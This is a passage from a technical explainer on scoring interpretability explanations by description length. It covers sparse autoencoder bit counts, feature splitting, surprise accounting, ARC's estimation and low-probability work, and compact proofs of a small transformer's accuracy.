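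By a rough calculation, nearly all of the autoencoder's compression comes from leaving out the errors. Suppose the sender also transmits the errors, and these are distributed like the activations but on a smaller scale. With 7% of the variance left, each error takes about 1.9 fewer bits than the activation, because ½ log2(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9. Over 768 numbers, that saves 1,473 bits, but sending the features takes 1,405. The autoencoder would then save only about 70 bits per token, or a little over 1%. This is a reason to compare autoencoders only with others that have the same error.

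### The cost of the dictionary

The formula also leaves out the decoder, on the grounds that the sender transmits it only once. At 8 bits per number (an assumption), the GPT-2 dictionary takes

25,000 × 768 × 8 ≈ 154 million bits

The autoencoder saves 5,376 − 1,405 = 3,971 bits per token compared with sending raw activations, so it makes up for the bits needed to send the dictionary after about 38,700 tokens. The dictionary adds 154 bits per token over a million tokens and 0.15 over a billion. Leaving a fixed-size dictionary out of the total therefore makes little difference when the dataset is large.

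Leaving out the dictionary's bits is misleading when the dictionary can grow with the data. A dictionary could, for example, have one entry for each activation vector that occurs in a million tokens. Naming an entry takes only 20 bits, so by the formula each token takes 27 bits, far less than the autoencoder's 1,405. But this dictionary compresses nothing, because it stores every vector in full. Each entry is a list of 768 numbers that the sender uses once, which adds 6,144 bits per token. The total is then about 6,170 bits per token, against about 1,560 for the autoencoder.

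### Choosing a dictionary for handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for choosing among autoencoders. The investigator sets a maximum error, trains autoencoders of various widths that stay within it, and rounds the feature strengths as coarsely as that limit allows. The investigator then measures how often each feature takes each rounded value and calculates the average number of bits an ideal code would need for that feature. The procedure selects the autoencoder with the smallest total across its features.

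They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. All the autoencoders they compared had the same error on new images. About 5 bits per strength were enough. Narrow dictionaries with many active features had long descriptions because there were so many strengths to transmit, and their features were small fragments or dots. Very wide dictionaries with few active features also had long descriptions because naming each feature took so many bits, and their features looked like whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

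The strokes are encouraging because nothing in the procedure requires them. But this is one small experiment on images instead of a language model's activations, and the researchers judged by eye which features were meaningful.

The procedure adds up the lengths of the individual features, though a code that used patterns among the features could be shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept the extra length because they want people to be able to understand each feature without looking at the others, a property they call independent additivity. A dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 312 million pairs, so nobody could study every pair.

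### When splitting a feature saves bits

The same arithmetic gives a test for feature splitting. Suppose two binary features, A and B, are each present for 10% of tokens. An autoencoder can represent them with one feature for A and one for B, both active when both are present, or with three features that are never active together: "A only", "B only" and "A and B". Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well.

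A feature that is present with probability p takes, on average,

H(p) = −p · log2 p − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p)

bits per token. If A and B are independent, both are present 1% of the time and each is present alone 9% of the time. Two features then cost 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits, and three cost 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. If A and B usually occur together, so that both are present 8% of the time, each is present alone only 2% of the time. Two features still cost 0.938 bits, but three cost 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits.

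| How often A and B are both present | Active features: two / three in dictionary | Bits: two / three in dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.938 / 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.938 / 0.685 |

The three-feature version has fewer active features on average in both rows, so an investigator who minimises that number always splits, while one who minimises bits splits only in the second row. Splitting starts to save bits when both are present for about 2.5% of tokens, two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

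The third feature also needs its own dictionary entry, which takes 6,144 bits for GPT-2 at 8 bits per number. The feature saves 0.253 bits per token, so the savings exceed the size of the entry after about 24,000 tokens.

Which description is shorter depends entirely on how often A and B occur together in the chosen text, so it can change when an investigator switches to another collection of documents, even though the network is the same. A saving in bits therefore isn't evidence that the network treats "A and B" as one thing. An investigator would need an intervention to show that.

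Counting active features can also make a good hierarchy look worse than a flat set of features. Suppose 10% of tokens concern animals and half of these concern birds. An ordinary autoencoder might learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together. An average of 0.1 features are then active per token, and encoding them takes 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits. A hierarchical code first encodes whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. This raises the average number of active features to 0.15 but takes only H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5) = 0.569 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the hierarchical code is always shorter, though in this example by less than 1%.

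### From directions to blocks

Some concepts don't fit a single direction. For example, the angle of a curve in a picture varies continuously, so an autoencoder may need many features for different angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on and off together. Within an active block, each direction's strength can take any value.

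Suppose a concept needs three numbers. With 24,000 separate features, describing it takes three names of 14.6 bits each and three strengths of 7 bits each, or about 65 bits. If an investigator groups the same directions into 8,000 blocks of three, the description takes one 13-bit name and three strengths. The strengths can now be negative, so they need 8 bits each, and the total is 37 bits. But a concept that needs only one number also takes 37 bits with blocks of three, compared with 22 bits as a separate feature. A description is therefore longer than necessary if the blocks are too large, which adds strengths, or too small, which adds names.

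Fel and colleagues measured description lengths for the image model DINOv3. Their total includes the reconstruction error and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which the simple formula leaves out. All three of their block methods gave shorter descriptions than methods based on single directions, and the best blocks typically had two to four dimensions. In an older image model, InceptionV1, they found that a well-known group of curve-detecting neurons all detect curves from one continuous family.

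They also tested the methods on artificial data made by adding up known shapes such as circles and spheres. The block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They generated this data to match the assumption behind blocks, so the results show that the methods work when the assumption holds. The shorter descriptions of DINOv3 are better evidence that it holds, at least roughly, in a real model.

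However, a block can take more effort to explain than a direction, and none of the bit counts so far include that effort. For example, "This feature is active on rabbit ears" is easier to understand than a map of how a three-dimensional region corresponds to parts of a face.

### The cost of understanding the parts

Gauderis and colleagues give this effort a term of its own. In their account, the length of an explanation has two parts:

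compositional description length = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost covers how the network's components are connected and what each one contains. It depends only on how the investigator divided up the network. The interpretation cost is the length of the instructions for translating those components into concepts a particular person understands, so it varies from person to person.

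In one example, a small classifier takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Describing it takes 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection. Written as one table of 4 × 64 weights, the classifier needs 2,096 bits. A second version sends half of the inputs through a bottleneck of four numbers, which the animal part and the colour part both read, and needs 1,824 bits. The colour part doesn't need the bottleneck, so a third version removes that connection and its eight weights, which saves 80 bits and brings the total to 1,744.

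The constants can change which version is shortest, though Gauderis and colleagues remark that the exact constants matter less than which version comes out shorter. The third version has six more components and connections than the single table and 56 fewer weights. If each component or connection took more than about 75 bits instead of 16, the single table would be the shortest. The third version is shorter than the second whatever the constants, because it is the second version with something removed.

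A shorter representation improves the explanation only if the parts don't become too much harder to understand. The parsimony criterion states this as an inequality:

decrease in representation cost ≥ increase in interpretation cost

For the classifier, separating colour from animals presumably makes the parts no harder to understand, so all 80 bits saved count. If the new parts had taken 100 more bits to interpret, the separation would have made the explanation worse.

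Nobody knows how to measure the interpretation cost in bits. Gauderis and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by choosing a code that always gives shorter lengths to representations that are easier to interpret. Shortening the representation then can't raise the interpretation cost, so every compression satisfies the criterion. They propose favouring properties such as sparsity, few dimensions and hierarchy.

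This moves the difficulty to the design of the code. Building such a code requires knowing which representations people find easier to understand, and the guarantee is lost if the code is based on a wrong guess. Experiments with people could test the guess. The code in the classifier example doesn't have the required property, as Gauderis and colleagues state, so the conclusion there rests on the judgement that the separated parts are no harder to interpret.

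The guarantee also applies only to their measure, the compositional description length, which they prove is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation in human terms. Lowering that limit from 1,824 to 1,744 doesn't show that the shortest explanation has become shorter. A representation with a higher limit could still have a shorter explanation that nobody has found.

### Readers with limited computation

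A short description can also be useless because it takes too long to work through. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without using any human games. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, so a program that repeats the whole training process with the same random choices would be a very short description of the final network. It would reproduce every weight exactly, but it would take an enormous amount of computation to run and would explain nothing about how the network chooses a move.

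To exclude such descriptions, Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that finish within a set number of steps, T. Among these they choose the program P that minimises

length of P + expected bits for the data, given P

The MDL total can also be computed with a time limit on the program. Epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes this total, and it measures the structure that an observer with this much computation can find. Time-bounded entropy is the number of bits then needed to encode the data, and it measures what still looks random to that observer.

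A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer sequence. If it turns 128 bits into a million, the generator and the seed together give a short description of the sequence. An observer who lacks the computing power to find the seed can't use that description. They need nearly a million bits to describe the sequence, and it has almost no structure to them. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for observers whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length.

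A longer description can also be better when computation time is limited. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which cells on a grid switch on or off at each step. With unlimited computation, the rules are enough to predict everything. An observer who can't simulate every cell does better with a longer description that lists the recurring moving objects and how they interact. A network's weights and wiring resemble the rules of the game. A list of features and circuits can be useful even if it takes more bits than the weights, because a person can use it to make predictions without performing every multiplication.

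Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to measure what a model can learn from a dataset, and they estimate it by training neural networks. Gauderis and colleagues suggest it as a better basis for measuring explanations, since ordinary description length puts no limit on the reader's computation. Using it this way would require deciding how many steps a human reader can take, and of what kind, and that choice could also change which candidate is simplest.

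### What should be short?

The 1,405 bits for GPT-2 describe the activations at one layer for one token. VPD, the weight decomposition covered earlier, describes the weights that a model needs at each position in a text. It needs an average of 205 pieces out of 10,000 per position, and naming them takes about 2,700 bits. The two figures come from different models, but they wouldn't be comparable even for the same model, because the first is enough to rebuild the activations, while the second identifies the weights that produced the output.

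Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want to shorten the step-by-step computation, or computational graph. The number of bits needed to state the weights can be a poor guide to how simple that computation is. A network that applies the same small table of weights in 50 successive layers takes few bits to state, but how it produces its outputs may be very hard to follow. Multiplying the inputs by a million unrelated weights and adding up the results is a single, easily understood step, but a network that does this takes millions of bits to state.

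Other researchers argue that we should compress the network's run over a whole dataset, including every activation and every step for every input. On this view, a sparse autoencoder doesn't have to be smaller than the network. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 19 million numbers, while a layer of GPT-2 Small has only about 7 million weights, so the dictionary fails as a compressed description of the layer alone. But the run over a dataset is far larger than either, and a dictionary of reusable features can shorten its description. A new input that combines features the investigator has already described adds little to the total, whereas a lookup table needs a new entry for every new input.

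The two views disagree about a network that is half the size of another but performs just as well. If the goal is a short description of the weights, the smaller network has a much shorter one. Supporters of the whole-run view reply that the smaller network probably does much the same work with its mechanisms packed more tightly, so a description of what happens on each input would be about as long.

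Under the whole-run view, if any program is allowed as a description, the network itself is a very short description of its own run, and an interpretability researcher has nothing left to improve. For example, on random inputs of 0s and 1s, stating network A's hidden state takes 1.5 bits per input, or 1,500 bits for 1,000 inputs, but someone can calculate all 1,000 hidden states from the inputs and the 18 bits of weights alone. The whole-run view therefore has to restrict descriptions to a particular form, such as a list of which parts are active on each input. The result then depends on what counts as a part and when a part counts as active, and those who hold this view have no agreed definition of either. Another possible restriction is to accept only a formal proof about the network's behaviour.

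The intended use can partly settle which description length to measure. Monitoring a model's internal states requires a short description of its activations, editing the model requires one of the weights that matter, and predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs requires one of the computation. There is still no general way to measure the length of this last kind of description. Whatever the use, two lengths can be compared only if both descriptions let the receiver recover the same thing, on the same inputs and within the same error.

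## Combining fit and simplicity into a decision

An investigator who knows how well each candidate fits and how many bits it takes still needs a rule for choosing among them. They can set a minimum fit and take the simplest candidate that reaches it, as Gauderis and colleagues recommend. They can take the candidate with the lowest MDL total, which is the bits for the description plus the bits for the corrections. Or they can report the whole trade-off frontier and let readers choose.

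### The same candidates under three rules

Suppose a network has eight yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2^8 = 256 possible combinations, so an investigator can run the network on all of them. A lookup table of the outputs takes 256 bits. A 20-bit rule gets 6 outputs wrong, and a 45-bit rule gets none wrong.

A sender who uses one of the rules must also tell the receiver how many outputs are wrong and which ones. The number can be anything from 0 to 256, so stating it takes log2 257 ≈ 8 bits. There are about 369 billion ways to pick 6 inputs out of 256, so naming the right set takes another 38.4 bits. The totals are

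20-bit rule: 20 + 8 + 38.4 = 66.4 bits
45-bit rule: 45 + 8 + 0 = 53 bits

The 45-bit rule has the lowest total. But an investigator who accepts an error rate of up to 3% chooses the 20-bit rule, which is wrong on 2.3% of the inputs. The frontier includes both rules but not the table, because the 45-bit rule is as accurate as the table and much shorter.

Now suppose only 32 of the inputs occur in practice, and the 20-bit rule is wrong on one of them. Stating the number of errors takes about 5 bits, and identifying that input takes another 5.

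| Description | Wrong out of 256 | Total bits | Wrong out of 32 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 256 | 0 | 32 |
| 20-bit rule | 6 | 66.4 | 1 | 30 |
| 45-bit rule | 0 | 53 | 0 | 50 |

All three results change. The 20-bit rule now has the lowest total, but its one error in 32 is 3.1%, which exceeds the 3% tolerance. The lookup table is now shorter than the 45-bit rule, so it becomes the simplest description that meets the tolerance and replaces the 45-bit rule on the frontier.

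The rule with the lowest total changes as the number of inputs grows, because the sender states a rule only once but has to send more corrections. The 45-bit rule takes 25 more bits to state than the shorter rule. At an error rate of 2.3%, identifying the shorter rule's errors takes 18.4 bits for 128 inputs and more than 25 bits beyond about 170 inputs.

An investigator who has the network can generate as many cases as they like. As the number of cases rises, any fixed difference in error rate between two descriptions eventually outweighs any fixed difference in length. Someone studying a picture classifier could therefore make the most accurate rule score best just by running more pictures.

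### When each rule suits a fully known network

Choosing the description with the lowest total makes sense when the number of inputs has a definite meaning, such as the size of the complete set, if that is small, or the number of predictions someone expects to make with the description. This method also assumes that a bit of correction matters as much as a bit of description. That is right for a sender who has to transmit the outputs exactly, but an investigator who has the network already has its outputs and could give each bit of correction a different weight, w. The totals for the 256 inputs are then 20 + 46.4w and 45 + 8w, and the 20-bit rule has the lower total whenever w is below about 0.65.

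A fit threshold suits someone who knows how much error their purpose allows. An error rate doesn't grow with the number of cases, so the choice stabilizes as the sample grows. But accuracy beyond the threshold doesn't count. With a tolerance of 3%, this method would select a 44-bit rule with seven errors over the 45-bit rule with none, to save one bit. An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall, and they could all fall on the inputs that matter most.

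Publishing the frontier is best when readers have different uses in mind. For any tolerance a reader sets, the frontier includes the simplest candidate that meets it. It also includes the candidate with the lowest total. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) plots the length of proofs about a small network's accuracy against how tight a guarantee each proof gives. But a frontier can contain too many candidates to help readers choose. Each added measure, such as internal fit, makes it harder for one candidate to beat another on every measure.

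So far, the fit scores in this example measure only outputs. If a network output "yes" for all 256 inputs, the description "always yes" would win under every rule because it takes hardly any bits and makes no errors, but it would not explain why the network does this.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. In a 2024 essay for ARC, Jacob Hilton proposes a way to score such explanations, which he calls surprise accounting. It applies to heuristic explanations, which are best guesses based on the assumption that there is no structure except where someone has pointed it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess if the digits have no pattern. Unlike a proof, such a guess can be revised if someone finds a pattern.

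The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of times something in it "just worked out" for no apparent reason, or equivalently the number of free parameters it has. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation. Both are measured in bits and added together, and a lower total is better. Hilton compares the sum to the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that adds a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of misfit.

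His example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The same eight inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two halves. Any gate's input may pass through a NOT gate first. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Chance of TRUE per input | Bits given the explanation | Total |
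|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a fair coin toss, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying that it is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the same outputs then carry 256 × log2(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits of surprise.

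The NOTs follow a pattern too. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the layer nearest the circuit's inputs, exactly one of each pair has a NOT, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, counting the two inputs of the final gate, so the pattern takes 15 bits. It makes the two halves start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If two matching gates are of different kinds, their outputs stay opposite, and if they are of the same kind, the opposition disappears on average. Someone who hasn't yet compared the gates expects each case half the time, so the correlation halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to

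0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125

The two gates in each of the seven matching pairs are of different kinds, and specifying this takes another 7 bits. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, and "something or its negation" is always TRUE. The explanation is now a proof, so no surprise remains.

Each of the circuit's 15 gates is either AND or OR, and each of their 30 inputs either has a NOT or doesn't, which makes 45 yes-or-no choices. The complete pattern fixes 23 of these choices, so about one in eight million random circuits would have it. The explanation therefore leaves 23 unexplained coincidences in the wiring instead of 256 in the outputs.

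The intermediate steps show how a search for the best explanation could fail. The pattern of NOTs lowers the total by only 0.08 bits. By the same method, adding the pattern of ANDs and ORs without the pattern of NOTs would raise the total by 7 bits, because the two halves would still look uncorrelated. The two patterns together save 84 bits, but a search that adds one pattern at a time and requires a clear improvement from each would stop at the final OR gate.

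The choice of explanation also depends on the number of inputs. Over 32 inputs, the OR-gate explanation takes a total of 14.3 bits, while the complete one still takes 23. The complete explanation has the lower total from 54 inputs upwards. An investigator who had checked 60 inputs would therefore already prefer it, and could use it to show that the other 196 outputs are TRUE without running the network on those inputs.

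### When a lookup table is good enough

When a network has memorised facts, it isn't obvious whether a lookup table counts as an explanation of what it does. Hilton considers the table good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Suppose a network has memorised an unrelated yes or no for each of 1,000 names. If the answers have no pattern, the table takes 1,000 bits and no other explanation takes fewer. But if the network answers for 900 of the names by a rule that takes 50 bits, then the rule, the number of exceptions and the list of exceptions together take about 524 bits, so the table is no longer good enough.

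An investigator can rarely be sure that no better explanation exists. Hilton suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. He could make this comparison for the circuit because he had built it, by choosing the top half at random, negating a copy and joining the two with an OR. For a trained network, the number of bits in the weights is an upper limit on the amount of optimisation, but the true amount could be far smaller.

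### Why MDL would choose "always TRUE"

According to Hilton, surprise accounting and MDL share a basic idea but solve different problems. MDL selects a model for a dataset, whereas surprise accounting evaluates explanations of an existing model.

In the circuit example, the natural dataset is the list of 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE. MDL selects the shortest model that fits, which ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. If the model has to contain gates, "x1 OR NOT x1" is enough. Both models fit the data perfectly in very few bits, but neither reflects the structure of the circuit that Hilton drew.

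Under surprise accounting, "always TRUE" does not reduce the total surprise. Among random circuits of this kind, 256 TRUEs in a row is the coincidence that needs explaining, so an explanation that just asserts it has all 256 bits of surprise itself. The complete pattern does better because someone can check it by looking at the gates and then deduce the outputs from it.

An investigator could also apply MDL to the gates instead of the outputs. Someone who knows the pattern can describe the circuit's 45 choices in 22 bits, so this approach could reward finding the pattern if stating it takes fewer than 23 bits. But it would give the same credit to a pattern in the wiring that had no effect on the output, whereas surprise accounting credits a pattern only if it makes the behaviour less surprising.

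### Surprising compared with what?

The 23-bit figure depends on what counts as a random circuit, which Hilton calls the reference class. His figures assume that ANDs and ORs are equally common and that half of all gate inputs have a NOT. If ORs were three times as common as ANDs, finding an OR at the end would take 0.42 bits and finding two matching gates of different kinds would take 1.42 bits, instead of 1 bit each. The complete explanation would then take 25.3 bits.

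A different kind of reference class changes the result far more. Among circuits made by negating a copy of one half and joining the two halves with a random gate, the only surprise is that the last gate is an OR, so the total is 1 bit. If investigators can choose the reference class after seeing the circuit, they can make almost anything look unsurprising. MDL avoids the same problem by requiring the code to be fixed in advance.

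Hilton doesn't impose an equivalent requirement. In his reply, he said he wants to allow explanations that use other reference classes, combine several, or rely on subjective ones that match no precise probability distribution. He conceded that much of the accounting is still informal. For a real network, it is also unclear whether an explanation's surprise should measure its length, how much it reveals about the activations, or the computation needed to use it. These measures can rank explanations differently.

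### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) originally planned to give a network a general-purpose explanation with adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent to minimize the total surprise. ARC has since adopted a more concrete test. *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computation.

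This would be useful for estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10^−18, so it would take about 10^18 random inputs to see it happen. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate each probability separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

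Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always allows an estimate at least this accurate, using about as much computation as N runs of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, suppose there is a simple structural reason to expect an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Unless the structure explains those 1s, the estimate may include them but must still use 0 for all the other inputs.

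An early version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could consist of just the average output. ARC closed it by requiring that the same explanation be usable to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. As in the "always TRUE" problem, a description that only repeats the fact in question can get a perfect score unless the test also covers something else.

Simplicity matters much less in the new test. ARC allows an explanation to be about as long as the network's weights and as hard for people to read, since an algorithm will use it. ARC now only caps the explanation's length, and it measures the trade-off between error and computation.

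### What ARC has achieved so far

The Alignment Research Center still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks, each trained on a simple task. It considers a network fully understood if the total surprise of an estimate of the network's accuracy, in bits, is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that produced the network.

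The smallest network in ARC's case study has 10 weights and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers, erring about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation divides the inputs into six regions, and in each one the network computes a simple weighted difference of the two numbers. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits. Comparing the two coefficients in four of the regions takes another 4 bits. In the other two regions, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2^11, which adds about 22 bits. ARC thinks the total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation involved.

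The method doesn't scale, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not a 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do, and built a larger network by hand that uses the same idea and is 99% accurate. But they couldn't turn this knowledge into a good estimate of the original network's accuracy, and they say even matching random sampling on that network would be a major breakthrough.

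ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study ordinary layered networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm starts from the known input distribution and calculates the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the activations one layer at a time, without ever running the network on an input.

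Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, but they also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), it often still took longer to run because the researchers hadn't optimised the code for their hardware.

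The current algorithms also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a public contest with ARC to improve them.

The result shows that assuming no structure can work very well when there is none. It doesn't test whether explanations help, because a random network has no learned structure to explain and the algorithm receives no explanation. In a trained network, the higher-order statistics that the algorithm leaves out can become important, and an explanation would have to specify which ones to track.

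The evidence from trained language models is less favourable. In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described experiments on models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate the probability that a model would rank a particular word or word piece highest, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Computation was limited to about 100,000 runs. The best method that used the model's internals beat plain sampling, but two methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the event, then corrected for having favoured them, did better. The internal method used only the last hidden layer, so the comparison doesn't show how well a fuller explanation would do.

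### Back to compression

ARC's current ideas about trained networks again involve description length. One is to describe a distribution from which the network's weights could plausibly have been randomly drawn. The distribution would contain all the structure in the weights, leaving only noise, so it would be a compressed description of them.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) connects this idea to sophistication, a relative of Kolmogorov complexity. The sophistication of a string is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication, because it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a short program can specify. Sophistication therefore measures only the structured part of a description, whereas an MDL total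 also includes the noise.

The shortest program can be very slow, as with AlphaZero, so the essay suggests that an explanation might consist of a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last. Together, they would trace the trade-off frontier between length and computing time.

These ideas are still tentative. According to the essay, ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to convey structure to an estimator. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who has returned to run ARC, distinguishes two assumptions behind the programme. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a neural network means training it. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its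 most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant at about 10%.

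## Testing rival descriptions by the proofs they support

ARC wants explanations that lead to good estimates, but new evidence can overturn an estimate. A stricter way to test a description is to use it to prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed such a test with funding from ARC. The investigator turns each rival description into a program that computes a number from the network's weights, and proves that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. One description is better than another if it guarantees a higher minimum accuracy with the same amount of computation, or the same minimum with less computation.

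### From a description to a guarantee

Two such programs need no description. One always returns 0, which is a true lower limit on any network's accuracy and takes no work. The other runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A description helps if it lets the program work out whether the network is right for many inputs at once.

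The program can't assume that the description is correct. If the description treats some part of the network as negligible, the program has to calculate how large that part's effect could be and assume that it always favours the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation because it replaces the unexplained part with the worst possible values instead of zeros, averages or values from another input. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 without the neglected part, and that part can raise or lower any answer's score by up to 1. The lead can shrink by at most 2, so the network is certainly right. If the neglected part could change a score by up to 2, the lead could shrink by 4, and the program would have to count the input as an error even if the network gets it right.

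A false description can therefore weaken the guarantee but not make it false. The program's steps, together with the general argument that its result is never too high, prove the guarantee. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in those steps. The description's length matters only through the time the program spends reading and checking it.

### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

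Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, with different random starting points, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layer. Their average accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences is 99.92%.

The researchers studied one of these networks closely and checked that the others work the same way. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. For the sequence 10, 12, 11, 3, about 73% of its attention goes to the 12. The head then copies what it attends to, which raises the output score of the 12 most. The order of the numbers has very little effect, and so does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the head. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely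 of such numbers.

The table shows four of the proofs, with averages over the 151 networks. Operations and unexplained dimensions (a measure explained below) are rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | What the program uses | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | Separate paths, little effect of order | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
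| Sub-cubic | Also: attention depends on a number's size | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | Also: one column times one row gives most of the attention table | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average of what it copies. If a sequence contains several different smaller numbers, the network does at least as well on it as on the worst sequence that repeats just one of them. The program therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 of these, each in a few variants. The program assumes the least favourable order for each combination, which lowers the guarantee only a little because order hardly matters. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

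For the sub-cubic proof, the program also uses the finding that attention rises with a number's size and hardly depends on the last number in the sequence. It groups all sufficiently small "other" numbers together and applies the worst case to all of them. When another number is too close to the largest, it counts the sequence as an error. Counting every sequence that contains a number exactly one below the largest as an error would by itself limit the guaranteed accuracy to about 94%.

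A program can also lose accuracy by bounding two quantities separately when they can't both be at their worst together. Suppose one part of the network adds 5 to the right answer's lead in case P and subtracts 5 in case Q, while another part does the opposite, give or take 0.1. The combined effect is never below −0.1, but the separate minimums are −5 and −5.1, so a program that adds them gets −10.1. The program can avoid this by moving the second part's average for each case into the first part, which leaves only the variation of 0.1 to bound separately. Without this step, the guarantee from the sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

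The low-rank proof replaces the 64-by-64 attention table with its largest column-times-row product, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. In theory this saves computation as networks grow, but in these small networks the proof takes about twice as many operations as the sub-cubic proof and certifies less, so it isn't on the trade-off frontier.

### What the 151 networks show about understanding

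Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every network. They compared the number of operations each proof required with the ratio of certified to true accuracy. Shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees. Brute force has a ratio of 1, while the cubic and sub-cubic proofs in the table have ratios of about 0.95 and 0.70.

They also wanted to know whether shorter proofs use more understanding of the network. To measure this, they introduced unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a separate score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof divides the network into three tables of 64 by 64 numbers and two of 64 by 4, for a total of 12,800 numbers, or 2^14 to the nearest power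 of two.

Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, and it doesn't establish that understanding causes proofs to be short. The definitions alone would lead us to expect some correlation, because a program usually has to examine the numbers that a description leaves unexplained. Unexplained dimensionality measures how much structure a proof assumes, not how accurately the network follows that structure.

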